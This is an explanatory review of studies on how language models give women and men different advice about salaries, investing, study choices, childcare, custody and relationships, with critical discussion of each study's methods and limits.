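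The correlation does not explain why the models behave this way. They might be reproducing stereotypes, or making predictions about what women and men want on average that could be partly accurate. The study does not show whether the difference comes from the original training text or from the developers' later adjustments. It covers US jobs, prompts in English and names that Americans associate with white people, so the pattern may differ for other countries, languages or names.

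### Why a different agenda is hard to notice

A woman who doubts a chatbot's salary recommendation can often check it against job adverts. According to figures from the job site Indeed, cited in OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026), 57.8% of US job adverts included pay information in September 2024, up from 18.4% in February 2020. If an advert offers $120,000 to $150,000 and the chatbot suggests asking for $115,000, she can see that the suggestion is too low. Developers can also check a model's pay estimates. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's with national figures for each occupation and found that those of GPT-5.4 match closely. But a model can be accurate about what marketing managers earn on average and still suggest different figures to a woman and a man with the same record.

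Job adverts don't show how highly a candidate should rank parental leave against equity. Suppose a chatbot advises Emily to start with remote work and flexible hours, and Matthew to start with stock options and relocation. Both lists are sensible, and Emily may well be happy with hers. Born and colleagues point out that such advice looks just like the personalization chatbots are supposed to provide. Emily would have reason to question her list only if she saw Matthew's, and people rarely see the advice someone else got. An employer, by contrast, has records of the terms it has offered women and men and can check them for a pattern.

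The order of the list matters because candidates negotiate only a few things, and a subject nobody raises won't be in the deal. Remote work can make a job possible for someone with small children. Equity can grow in value, and work with clients brings contacts and visibility that may lead to promotion. If women regularly ask for flexibility and men for equity, their careers could diverge even if their starting salaries are the same. This is plausible, but the audit didn't follow anyone's career, so it provides no evidence that this happens.

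### Earlier salary tests and a misleading example

Salary advice can reveal differences that a knowledge test misses. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) told four models that they were, for example, female, Hispanic or a refugee, and gave them 1,800 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Scores differed significantly in only five of 720 comparisons between identities, and in only two after a correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers then had users with these identities ask what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. The suggested salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%), and women often got lower figures.

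Most of the 400 comparisons were between ethnic groups or types of migrant, and only 40 compared a man with a woman, so the 27.8% doesn't measure the gender gap. The contrast with the knowledge test is also less clear than it looks, because the test assigned the identity to the model, while the salary question assigned it to the user. In another experiment, users submitted answers to the test questions and asked whether they were right. The significant differences there all went the other way, with the models accepting women's answers more often than men's. This included wrong answers, which doesn't help someone trying to learn. The difference between the tasks still makes sense, because a multiple-choice question has a correct answer, while the user's identity has more room to influence a suggested salary.

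Many people know this research through an example that is not in the paper. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reported that ChatGPT's o3 model advised a man to request $400,000 and an otherwise identical woman to request $280,000. The article included screenshots credited to Ivan Yamshchikov, one of the paper's authors. TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report* repeated the figures alongside the study's results and added that the applicants were medical specialists in Denver.

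The example is not typical of those results. The paper does not list o3 among its models, and its salary results come from 30 runs of each prompt, whereas the screenshots show one reply to each applicant. The job was in medicine, which along with law had the largest gaps, according to The Next Web. In the social sciences, the recommendations for women and men were nearly identical. Birchtree's blog post *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* compares the example with the paper's charts and concludes that typical gaps were much smaller. The largest average gap in the Harvard and MIT audit was $15,915, about an eighth of the $120,000 gap in the screenshots.

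The blogger also asked o3 the question once for each applicant, and the woman got the higher figure, though the blogger acknowledges that one attempt proves nothing. When the blogger asked for reasons instead of just a number, the reply mentioned the pay gap between female and male doctors and advised the woman to open 5% to 10% above the 75th percentile of local salaries to offset it. A model can therefore also use the pay gap to justify a higher request, and audits that ask only for a number cannot detect such reasoning.

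Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* that women often negotiate less aggressively because they meet discrimination when they push harder. An adviser might therefore also have a reason to suggest that a woman open with a lower request, but she can only weigh up that advice if the adviser explains it. Without an explanation, she has no way of knowing that her gender played a part.

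The same study shows that ChatGPT already had a gap in men's favour in 2024. That June, Geiger and colleagues sent 395,200 queries to four versions of ChatGPT about the opening salary request of a recent graduate joining Google. When the graduate asked, all four versions recommended more for "he/him" than for "she/her", by about $1,000 on average, or 1% of the salary. When the employer asked, the results for gender were inconsistent. Other details mattered far more. For example, the recommended salary was about $18,500 higher on average for a computer science degree than for a history degree. OpenAI has long since replaced these versions. Because the job, city and prompts were different, the smaller gap in 2024 does not show that the problem has grown since then.

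### Investing and saving

In all of these salary studies the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so women and men asked the same question. That is reasonable for pay, because although US users send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages and earnings, OpenAI found only modest gender differences in what they ask. People with typically feminine names were slightly more likely to ask for a calculation, such as converting an hourly wage into a yearly salary. Women's and men's questions about investing differ more, and this affects the advice they get.

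For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on saving and investing. The researchers then simulated whole lives. At each age, they took a request written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, filled in the simulated person's finances, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second query turned the reply into numbers for saving and investment. The simulated person followed the advice for that year, and the process repeated the next year. To compare the sexes, the researchers ran the simulation once with requests written by women and once with requests written by men, keeping luck in jobs and markets the same.

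In the March 2026 version of the study, women's requests led to $59,890 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than men's requests. People saved almost the same amount in both cases, but in response to women's requests the model advised them to keep 3.5 percentage points less of their money in risky assets, mainly broad share funds. Such funds can lose value in a bad year but tend to grow more over several decades.

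The researchers then separated the effect of what women write from the effect of being labelled a woman. They took the 83% of requests that did not mention the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random, so that some women's requests carried a man's label and some men's requests carried a woman's. The difference in the recommended share of risky assets was 1.46 percentage points in total:

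- A request written by a woman lowered the share by 0.92 points, whichever label it carried.
- A woman's label lowered it by 0.54 points, whoever had written the request.

About two-thirds of the gap therefore came from the requests and one-third from the label. Women wrote more about debt, credit unions and fixed-term savings accounts, and men more about stocks and investment strategies. A chatbot is not discriminating when it discusses debt with someone who asks about debt, but different answers to the same request are harder to defend. Choukhmane and colleagues leave open whether those differences reflect a reasonable guess about women's tolerance for risk or reproduce a bias.

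The label has a small effect. On savings of $100,000, it would move $540 out of shares and similar assets. If wealth changed in proportion to the risky share, the label alone would reduce wealth at 60 by about 0.6%. It may matter more in ordinary use, because the gap between the sexes was considerably larger in requests where people stated their gender themselves. If people followed GPT-5.2's advice, more than 99% of them would own shares, far more than do now, so the model was not telling women to avoid the stock market.

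In a July 2026 update, Choukhmane and colleagues report similar main results for Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Adding labels for race left the recommendations essentially unchanged, which suggests that models do not adjust investment advice to every identity a user states.

The split between request and label may understate the model's part, because writing style can also signal gender. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of gender, race and age in a user's writing consistently influenced models' answers in five areas, including salaries. If GPT-5.2 can recognize a woman's phrasing, some of the 0.92 points may be a reaction to the writer's gender rather than to the request's content. The added label probably limits this effect, since it states the writer's gender explicitly, but it may not remove it.

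Gender differences in older models' investment advice were often larger. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav held 2,400 conversations with GPT-4 in which a 30-year-old with $150,000 asked where to invest it. The only gender cue was a job, such as nurse or web developer, and the researchers matched the incomes of the typically female and typically male jobs. GPT-4 suggested starting or investing in a business in 61% of replies to people in male-dominated jobs and 29% to people in female-dominated ones. It suggested speculative investments such as cryptocurrency in 49% and 21% of replies, respectively. People in female-dominated jobs more often received suggestions to pay off debt, buy insurance or see a financial adviser. Some people in male-dominated jobs might have been better off with these more cautious suggestions.

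Because a job reveals more than a person's gender, Etgar and colleagues ran a further 1,600 conversations with female and male nurses and female and male web developers. Men still received the business suggestion about 14 percentage points more often than women with the same job, and web developers received it about 17 points more often than nurses. The researchers also describe the tone towards women as more patronizing, but the scores on their measure were 0.0111 and 0.0109, a difference of about 2% that few readers would notice.

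When a user gives no figures, a model may also guess how much money she has. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 replies from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, to fictional people in India who asked for financial advice. Their profiles varied in gender, caste, age, education, employment and location, but did not state what they earned or owned. GPT-4o had to estimate this and project what each person would have after following its advice. In the simplest version of the test, it estimated that men started with 60% more than comparable women, and it projected that the gap would narrow to 47% after the advice.

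GPT-4o also steered women more often towards cautious saving, community support, work from home and basic financial literacy, and men towards investment, business and professional networks. Mahajan reports that naming the person's district cut the gap in projected resources to 7.9%. However, the paper's averages for the same profiles are still about 47% higher for men, so it is unclear how much this narrowed the gap.

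Women and men may get different advice from a model even when they state their income and savings. Etgar and colleagues included both sums in every prompt, and GPT-4 still gave different suggestions to female and male nurses on the same salary.

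## Are young women pointed towards different studies, jobs and ambitions?

They often are. When a school student asks what to study, language models tend to rank caring subjects such as nursing higher for a young woman and technical subjects such as physics higher for a young man. The difference is large when a model has to rank a fixed list and is told little about the student except gender. It is less consistent when the model can suggest anything. There is also some evidence that models attribute different ambitions to women and men, but it comes from small or poorly documented studies.

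A woman's choice of field can affect her income more than anything she asks for in a job negotiation. For example, when Geiger and colleagues asked ChatGPT for salary advice, the applicant's degree affected the advice far more than gender did.

### An undecided student with a list

Dai, Ma and Wu (2026), in *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*, had language models advise a high-school student who was unsure what to study. The student listed 16 university subjects and asked the model to rank them. The prompts differed only in the student's gender (male, female or unstated) and language (English or Chinese). Another set of prompts asked the model to rank 16 jobs.

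Half of the options on each list, such as nursing, psychology, kindergarten teaching and social work, require a lot of empathy, according to scores from language models. The other half, such as physics, mining engineering, accountancy and construction work, require little. The models ranked the high-empathy options much higher for women than for men.

The table below starts from a high-empathy option that a model would put in the top half of the list for 50% of male students. It gives the approximate percentage for other students, calculated from the study's published coefficients.

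| Task and language | Odds ratio, women compared with men | Men | Gender unstated | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects, English | 4.1 | 50% | 78% | 81% |
| Subjects, Chinese | 5.1 | 50% | 65% | 84% |
| Jobs, English | 7.0 | 50% | 79% | 88% |
| Jobs, Chinese | 5.6 | 50% | 67% | 85% |

These effects are much larger than those in advice on job negotiation, where the highest odds ratio Born and colleagues found was 2.32, for remote work.

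In English, students whose gender was unstated got nearly the same ranking of subjects as women. The models mainly adjusted their advice when the student was male, by moving subjects like nursing down and subjects like physics up. In Chinese, the ranking for students of unstated gender fell between those for women and men. A young woman who writes in English may therefore lose little by mentioning her gender, but she will still hear less about engineering than a young man who mentions his.

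The options the models favoured for women are not all worse. Models rated medicine, a high-empathy subject, at 89 out of 100 for attractiveness and surveying at 64. Low-empathy jobs include construction work. The models were sorting women and men by type of work, which is different from steering women towards lower pay or status.

The sorting would probably be less stark in an ordinary conversation. The lists include only the subjects with extreme scores, not those in between, such as economics and architecture. The student also mentions no grades or interests, so gender is almost the only thing a model can use to tailor its answer.

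Dai and colleagues attribute the rankings to a stereotype that women are more empathetic. In a separate experiment, they gave six models and 626 adults very short stories, such as one about someone comforting a crying person, and asked whether the main character was more likely to be a man or a woman. The models chose a woman 22 to 50 percentage points more often than people did, depending on the language and the kind of empathy. But nursing and physics differ in more than empathy. Men make up less than a third of the workforce in education, nursing and social work in China, and a model that had only learned which jobs men and women do would produce a similar ranking.

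According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the early chatbots ChatGPT and LLaMA suggested secretarial work mostly to women and trades mostly to men. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) tested five Llama-based models in English, Spanish and German, and found significant biases by country as well as by gender in the occupations the models recommended.

### A student who already has a field

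*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gap disappears once a student says what she is good at. It used 360 fictional final-year students who wanted to take a master's degree, combining three genders (male, female and transgender), three financial backgrounds and 40 nationalities. Each student asked for three universities, with programmes, where they had a good chance of acceptance. One version of the prompt added the student's current field, a distinction-level record and "stellar internships".

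Without this addition, the models steered men towards engineering and women towards social policy. When the prompt described a strong engineering background, women still received many social policy suggestions. These are unlikely to mislead an engineering student, who can see that such programmes don't fit, but each one takes up one of the three suggestions she asked for.

The researchers also scored how well the recommended programmes matched the student's field. They sorted fields and programmes into five broad areas, then divided the number of areas the two shared by the number that applied to either. For an engineering student, a pure engineering programme would score 1, one that combined engineering with social science would score 0.5, and one in social science alone would score 0. The average score was 0.69 for women and 0.79 for men with Llama 3.1, 0.45 and 0.51 with Gemma, and 0.72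 and 0.79 with Mistral.

All three gaps favour men, but their size is uncertain. The study had equal numbers of women, men and transgender students in each financial group, so averaging the scores by gender or by finances should give about the same overall result. For Llama, the average is 0.70 by gender but 0.63 by finances. This may be because the researchers could use a larger share of the replies to some groups than to others.

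Another of the study's results points the other way. When the prompt gave only the student's gender, without nationality or finances, the programmes that each model recommended most often to women and men were very similar:

| Model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Data science | Computer science |
| Gemma 7B | Business administration | Business administration in economics |
| Mistral 7B | Computer science | Computer science |

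These models clearly did recommend technical subjects to women, although the most common suggestion doesn't show what else was on the list. Nationality may explain some of the social policy suggestions, since social policy was Gemma's top recommendation for British, Indian and Nigerian students when the prompt gave only their nationality. The problem was much clearer for transgender students. Two of the models gave gender studies as their top recommendation for them, and the third gave social work.

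All three models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). Shailya and colleagues chose them partly because small models are practical for real chatbots, but they acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

### Equal amounts of information

*Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) used the most realistic questions and found no overall gender difference. The researchers collected 434 questions about education, jobs, investment and health that people had posted on Reddit, Quora and MarketWatch. One was from a 27-year-old who had lost a sales job and disliked sales, and another was from a biology graduate who wanted to apply to medical school. The researchers made a female and a male version of each question and sent both to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 7B.

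They were looking for what they call entropy bias, a difference in the amount of information that a model gives women and men. One of their measures was Shannon entropy, which rises as a text uses more different words and uses them more evenly. If p(x) is the share of the text made up by the word x, the entropy H is:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Suppose a reply to a woman consisted only of the words "nurse, teacher, counsellor, midwife", and a reply to a man only of "engineer, programmer, analyst, architect". Each word makes up a quarter of its reply, so both replies have an entropy of 2 bits. If the woman's reply repeated "nurse" instead of including "midwife", its entropy would fall to 1.5 bits. Entropy therefore reflects repetition within a reply, but not the difference between the careers in the two original lists.

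Prabhune and colleagues found no significant difference between replies to women and men in any of the four subject areas as a whole. Two other measures of vocabulary gave the same result, as did GPT-4o, used as a judge. This is evidence that models don't generally give women thinner answers. It doesn't show that women and men hear about the same jobs, because a long and varied reply to a woman can still leave out the job she would have chosen.

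Varied wording is also only a rough measure of how much information a reply contains, because a rambling reply can have a richer vocabulary than a precise one. One step in the published procedure describes calculating entropy from characters instead of words. If the researchers did this, they would have been very unlikely to find a difference on that measure, since most English texts use letters in similar proportions.

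The results for single questions were less reassuring, because in most cases the replies to the two versions differed substantially. Sometimes the woman got the better reply and sometimes the man did, so the differences largely cancelled out in the averages. Prabhune and colleagues point out that this doesn't help a user who asks only one question and may get the worse reply.

However, chance differences between replies would cancel out in much the same way, so the researchers ran some of the questions 50 times and compared the averages for women and men. A gap that persists over 50 runs is much better evidence of a gender effect than a judge's preference between two single replies.

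Advice can be slanted even when women and men receive the same advice. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of career essays written with an AI assistant, found that a model with neutral instructions defaulted to stereotypically male, agentic content for both women and men.

### The ambitions of invented characters

Stories can also show what a model associates with women's and men's lives. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write 40 stories each about a man, a woman, a non-binary person and "a person". The character bought a car, went through college, applied for jobs or had experiences the prompt didn't specify.

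The men's goals often involved career success and leadership. Securing a job and overcoming unemployment came up six times each, and some stories presented the man as a provider or an adventurer. The women were ambitious too, but their goals were more often academic, such as excelling in environmental science or psychology (four times) or getting through college as the first in their family to attend (three times). Growth and discovery were common symbols in the women's stories, and one included the phrase "the key to her newfound independence".

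Gaba and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT associated men with careers and assertiveness, and women with growth and emotions. Their counts give this only modest support. The most common goals they report appeared six times in 40 stories, and the prompts about college and job applications supplied part of the plot. The stories also showed women as driven. The researchers counted "resilience" 27 times in the women's stories and "resilient" 16 times in the men's, and "determination" 13 times in the women's and five times in the men's.

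Personal growth and gaining independence were explicit goals mainly in the stories about "a person". ChatGPT called this character "she" in 22 stories and "he" in 15, so some of these goals probably belonged to women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that ten models also consistently over-represented female characters across occupations, but that having more women in the stories did not remove the stereotypes.

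Workplace Insight (2024) reported on older tests in which open-source models in particular tended to write stories where men were engineers, teachers and doctors, and frequently made women domestic servants, cooks or prostitutes. ChatGPT's stories about ambitious students are much less crude, but the tests used different models and prompts, so the difference doesn't show that models have improved.

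It is also unclear how well a model's fiction predicts its advice. A model that writes about a woman studying psychology may still recommend engineering to a woman who asks what to study. Invented details have a more direct effect in a job application. Stanford (2025) describes research in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical women and men from the same initial information and made the women younger and less experienced. A graduate who sent such a résumé uncorrected could end up applying for a more junior job than she needed to.

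### A consultancy's test of advice to young people

LLYC's *Illusion of Equality* (2026) covers more areas of young people's lives than any of the academic tests. LLYC is a communications consultancy, and its report opens with a manifesto calling on readers to challenge AI. In 2025 the company asked five models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3 8B) 100 open-ended questions on subjects such as studies, friendship, heartbreak and self-esteem. The questions were written as if from users aged 16 to 20 or 21 to 25 in 12 countries, most of them in Latin America.

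LLYC counts 9,600 replies to the open-ended questions and 5,040 to questions answered with a number or a category, such as a profession. Another 954 replies went to characters created for one gender only, such as a feminist or an incel (a man who describes himself as involuntarily celibate). Comparing these characters cannot isolate the effect of gender, because their problems differ too. At least some of LLYC's figures on whether models blame society or the individual come from these 954 replies.

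The report describes its method only briefly, and the totals do not add up. Asking 100 questions for 12 countries and two age groups on five models should produce 12,000 replies, even before counting women's and men's versions separately. LLYC does not list all its questions, say how often it repeated them or test whether the differences could be due to chance. It identified topics partly by counting words and ignoring their order, so "dress elegantly" and "it doesn't matter how you dress" might both count as fashion advice. The English edition is an AI-assisted translation of the Spanish one, which LLYC treats as authoritative.

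LLYC found that the models recommended engineering to young men twice as often as to young women, and promoted health careers about three times as strongly to women as to men. They also directed women towards social sciences up to three times as often as men. The direction of these differences matches the rankings in Dai and colleagues' experiment, which makes it more credible. Their size is hard to interpret, because "twice as often" could mean 40% of replies against 20%, or 2% against 1%.

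The models also suggested different ways to earn a living to young women and young men. When users asked whether they could make money doing what they loved, the suggestions to men included graphic design and starting an online business, while those to women included creating content about fashion and urban dance, or working with brands. LLYC considers the women's options more volatile. This is plausible, but a few quoted examples cannot show how typical these suggestions were. Some differences ran against the stereotype. For example, the models encouraged women to acquire digital skills 23% more often than men.

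Young women interested in science and technology got replies up to 1,000 characters (roughly 160 words) longer than other users did. According to LLYC, the extra text consisted of warnings and advice on resilience. LLYC sees the longer replies as a psychological barrier because they remind a young woman that she may not belong in her chosen field, although they would look like an advantage if only the amount of information were measured. Some women might find a frank warning useful, particularly alongside practical help, but a student who only wanted to know which course to take might wonder why she needed so much encouragement.

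LLYC says the models sound like a friend to young women and a coach to young men. They used personal phrases such as "I understand you" 2.5 times as often with women, and direct instructions such as "do", "say" and "go" more often with men. If this carries over to career questions, a woman who asks how to lead a team could get sympathy where a man would get a list of steps. But the gap in appeals to friendship is smaller than LLYC's comparison suggests. About one in three replies to women appealed to friendship, which LLYC says is up to 13% more than for men. If that is a relative difference, about 30% of replies to men did the same.

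Two larger commercial models, Grok (37.9%) and GPT-5.1 (32.4%), accounted for most of the replies that differed between women and men in this test. Llama accounted for 15.6% and Mistral for 14.1%. The breakdown leaves out Gemini. LLYC suggests that Llama and Mistral differed less because they gave more generic answers.

On appearance, LLYC reports that the three commercial models referred to fashion 48% more often with young women than with young men. This is a relative difference and doesn't mean that 48% of replies mentioned fashion. The models sometimes brought up clothes when the question was about something else, such as how to deal with a fear of certain environments. LLYC's charts give the share of replies that referred to clothing and to physical appearance:

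| Model | Clothing, men | Clothing, women | Physical appearance, men | Physical appearance, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9% | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 | 7% | 10% | 23% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7% | 12% | 17% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 8% | 15% | 7% | 10% |
| Mistral Small | 6% | 11% | 13% | 13% |

Every model mentioned clothing more often to women, by 3 to 7 percentage points. References to physical appearance were split much more evenly, and GPT-5.1 and Grok made slightly more of them to men. LLYC's claim that AI tells girls their biggest project is their body therefore goes well beyond its own figures.

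When giving advice about bodies, the models associated a good body with strength and usefulness for men, and with authenticity and self-acceptance for women. When users asked how to feel better emotionally or get over a breakup, the models recommended sport or the gym up to twice as often to young men as to young women. Exercise can help both men and women with low mood, so young women may have missed out on a useful suggestion.

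## What does the advice assume about marriage, children and care?

Language models tend to treat childcare as more a mother's job than a father's. They rate mothers as slightly more responsible for looking after a baby, and after a divorce some give a mother more time with the children than they give a father with the same problems. In advice about troubled relationships, models often assume that the couple will stay together, but nobody has shown that they do so more for women than for men. There is very little research on advice about whether to marry, whether to have children or how to return to work after having them.

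Similar assumptions appear in advice on other subjects. DeepSeek often assumed that women would marry, and the models in the negotiation audit ranked parental leave higher for women who had not mentioned children.

### Who is responsible for a baby

Intensive mothering is the belief that a good mother always puts her child before her own career and leisure, follows expert guidance, and gives whatever time, energy and money the child needs. The term comes from Hays's 1996 book *The Cultural Contradictions of Motherhood*. Because the belief makes the mother the main carer, a father can do much less and still count as a good father.

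Some mothers turn to chatbots to escape this kind of pressure. *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) describes mothers shifting from Facebook parenting groups to ChatGPT and Gemini to avoid other people's judgement. If the chatbots' answers rest on the same belief, these mothers may face the same expectations in more polite wording.

Xiu and Sun (2025), in *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, tested whether models assign more responsibility for infant care to mothers. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 rated 69 statements about infant care, including feeding, sleep, safety and early learning, on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant that the task was more the carer's responsibility. The prompts described the carer as a mother, a father or simply a parent, and asked either what the carer should do or what the carer does. Each model answered 25 times in each of these six conditions,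 which produced 300 sets of ratings.

Mothers scored 92.1 on average, parents of unstated gender 90.8 and fathers 88.7. The models rated fathers lower than mothers quite consistently, but by only 3.4 points, and both scores are close to the maximum. The gap is large relative to the variation between sets of ratings (Cohen's d of about 0.86, calculated from the published averages). Each set averages 69 answers, so the scores vary little and even a small difference produces a large effect size. The carer's role accounted for about 11% of the variation.

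The score for "parent" was closer to the mothers' score than to the fathers'. It was significantly higher than the fathers' score, but the difference from the mothers' score was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07). The clearer effect is therefore that the models expected less of fathers. (The article's discussion section states that the parent of unstated gender scored lowest, which contradicts its own results.)

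Xiu and Sun chose one model trained mainly on Western text and one trained mainly on Eastern text, but the two did not differ significantly in how they treated mothers and fathers. Two models are a small sample, however. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) tested ten recent models on other tasks and found that some had opposite biases.

The models also gave these ratings without being asked for advice, apparently answering as if they were the mother, father or parent in question. A gap of 3.4 points might make no visible difference to advice about a baby who won't sleep, or it might affect whether the advice mentions the father at all.

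### Describing care and prescribing it

Mothers do more childcare than fathers, but many people reject the idea that they should. When a model rates mothers as more responsible, the rating might only describe how families live, and it would then be odd to call it a bias.

In Xiu and Sun's study, the models prescribed a gap between mothers and fathers as well as describing one. If they were only describing, the gap should be clear when the question is what parents do, and shrink or disappear when the question is what parents should do. The gap did not change significantly between the two versions of the question (p = 0.63 for the interaction).

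The test isn't precise enough to show that the two gaps are equal. With about 50 sets of ratings for each combination of carer and question, it could easily have missed a difference of one or two points, which is large relative to a total gap of 3.4. The "do" version is also an imperfect measure of what parents do, because it measures how responsible a parent is for a task rather than how many hours they spend on it, and the word "responsible" already suggests a duty.

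Scores for all carers were higher under "should" (92.2) than under "do" (88.9), the reverse of what Xiu and Sun had predicted. Xiu and Sun suggest that the models, like people, give more idealistic answers when a question concerns good parenting. If the effects of role and wording add up, fathers under "should" and mothers under "do" would both score about 90.4. An ideal father would then be rated roughly as responsible as an ordinary mother, while an ideal mother would score about 93.8.

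Xiu and Sun also examined whether the models' general attitudes could explain the gap. They had both models complete a 26-item questionnaire on gender equality, then used a mediation analysis to test whether the carer's role affected the attitude score and the score in turn affected the ratings. They found no such effect. Attitude scores did not predict the ratings (p = 0.84), and the gap between mothers and fathers was practically the same after they controlled for attitudes.

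The researchers conclude that the gap probably comes from associations that particular prompts trigger, and not from a consistent position on gender. The analysis only weakly supports this, because the scores for egalitarian attitudes averaged 6.73 out of 7 and hardly varied, so the data can't show what less egalitarian answers would go with. But the high scores do show that a model can agree with almost every statement in favour of equality and still expect more of mothers. A developer who tests only its stated attitudes would miss the problem.

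Advice can turn a description of what mothers usually do into a prescription without using the word "should". Suppose a woman who is about to return to work asks for a weekly schedule. If the model assumes, correctly on average, that the mother takes the baby to nursery, it may plan her mornings around the nursery run and never suggest that her partner could do it. A couple who followed this schedule would divide the work in the traditional way.

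### Custody after a divorce

Sometimes the user wants a description. A woman who asks how a court is likely to divide her children's time needs an accurate forecast, even if she disagrees with how courts decide such cases.

Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, gave four models a detailed divorce case and told them to apply Czech law. One parent had one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking, large secret debts or violence towards the other parent. Two versions of the case gave the same facts, but one called the parents Adam and Eve and the other called them Parent 1 and Parent 2. Each model answered 20 times for every combination. The table shows the average share of the children's time that went to the parent with the problem.

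| Model | Adam | Parent 1 (same facts as Adam) | Eve | Parent 2 (same facts as Eve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 27% | 33% | 30% |
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 39% | 41% | 42% |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam, but this may be partly because she had taken parental leave and earned less. The same was true of Parent 2, and these details could reveal that parent's gender. Comparing Eve with Parent 2 still gives better evidence of the effect of a woman's name, which added 14 percentage points with Claude, about 3 or 4 with Gemini and GPT-5 nano, and nothing with Llama.

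Claude's figures need checking before anyone relies on them. When Eve had repeatedly harmed the children, Claude gave her an average of 67% of the children's time, compared with 8% for Adam and 3% for Parent 2. When she had been violent towards Adam, she got 68%. The computer program may sometimes have recorded Adam's share as Eve's. If so, her real share in the second case would be 32%, close to Parent 2's 30%. This would be hard to check because the researchers generally did not keep the full text of the replies. They describe the results as preliminary and ran no significance tests.

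Even if a model does answer mothers and fathers differently, the difference could reflect a prediction of what courts will do. Czech custody law is neutral between mothers and fathers, but courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024. That was down from 86.6% in 2012, while awards to both parents rose from 5.2% to 27.4%. A model trained on older cases might overestimate a mother's chances of sole custody. She might then turn down a reasonable settlement, and a father might give up time with his children that a court would have granted him. A good reply would distinguish what the law requires from what courts tend to do, and describe how court decisions have changed.

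### Staying or leaving

In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) had four models give advice on 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people describe their relationship problems and readers vote on the replies. Each model received only the text of the post. Van Nuenen compared the models' advice with the most popular substantial comment on each post by counting words.

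The models used terms for warning signs, such as "red flag" and "gaslighting", about as often as the commenters did, but they were less likely to go on to recommend leaving. The leave ratio in the table is the share of "leave" words, such as "leave" and "break up", among all "leave" and "stay" words. The third column covers 153 posts where at least 70% of the human comments leaned towards leaving, often because of controlling behaviour or infidelity. The last column counts terms such as "boundaries", "healing" and "self-worth" per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

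| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 clearest posts | Therapeutic terms per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 | 11.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 | 9.5 |

In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticized her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling behaviour, told her that she did not need his permission to live her life and urged her to plan her exit. GPT-4.1-nano called her frustration understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. That advice assumes the marriage will continue and makes her responsible for improving it. The conversation could also put her at risk if her husband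 reacts badly.

In 891 posts, all four models independently classified the problem as harmful, yet their average leave ratio was only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the top comments. Uncertainty about the situation therefore doesn't fully explain the models' caution. They could also write blunter advice when instructed to. When van Nuenen told them to reply as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%.

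But the forum is an extreme standard. Its voting system rewards confident, blunt replies from strangers who have heard one side of the story and will never learn what happened next. Telling someone to leave also assumes she has money and somewhere to go. Van Nuenen therefore uses the comments as a point of comparison, not as a model of good advice.

The word counts are crude too. "Communicate" counts as a "stay" word, so a reply about how to communicate a decision to leave would score partly as advice to stay. The gap on the 153 clearest posts is wide partly because van Nuenen selected them for the commenters' tendency to recommend leaving. The models' leave ratios also rose on these posts, which suggests that the models responded to the seriousness of the problem. In a check on 50 pairs of replies, human readers judged the Reddit comment more in favour of leaving in 76% of pairs and the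 model's reply more therapeutic in 96%. All four models were small or cheap, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

Van Nuenen does not break down any result by the poster's gender. The study shows what kind of reply people tend to get when they write about their relationships, including women with controlling husbands. It can't show whether a man with a controlling wife would get more encouragement to leave. Women and men may write about different problems, so testing that would take an audit experiment.

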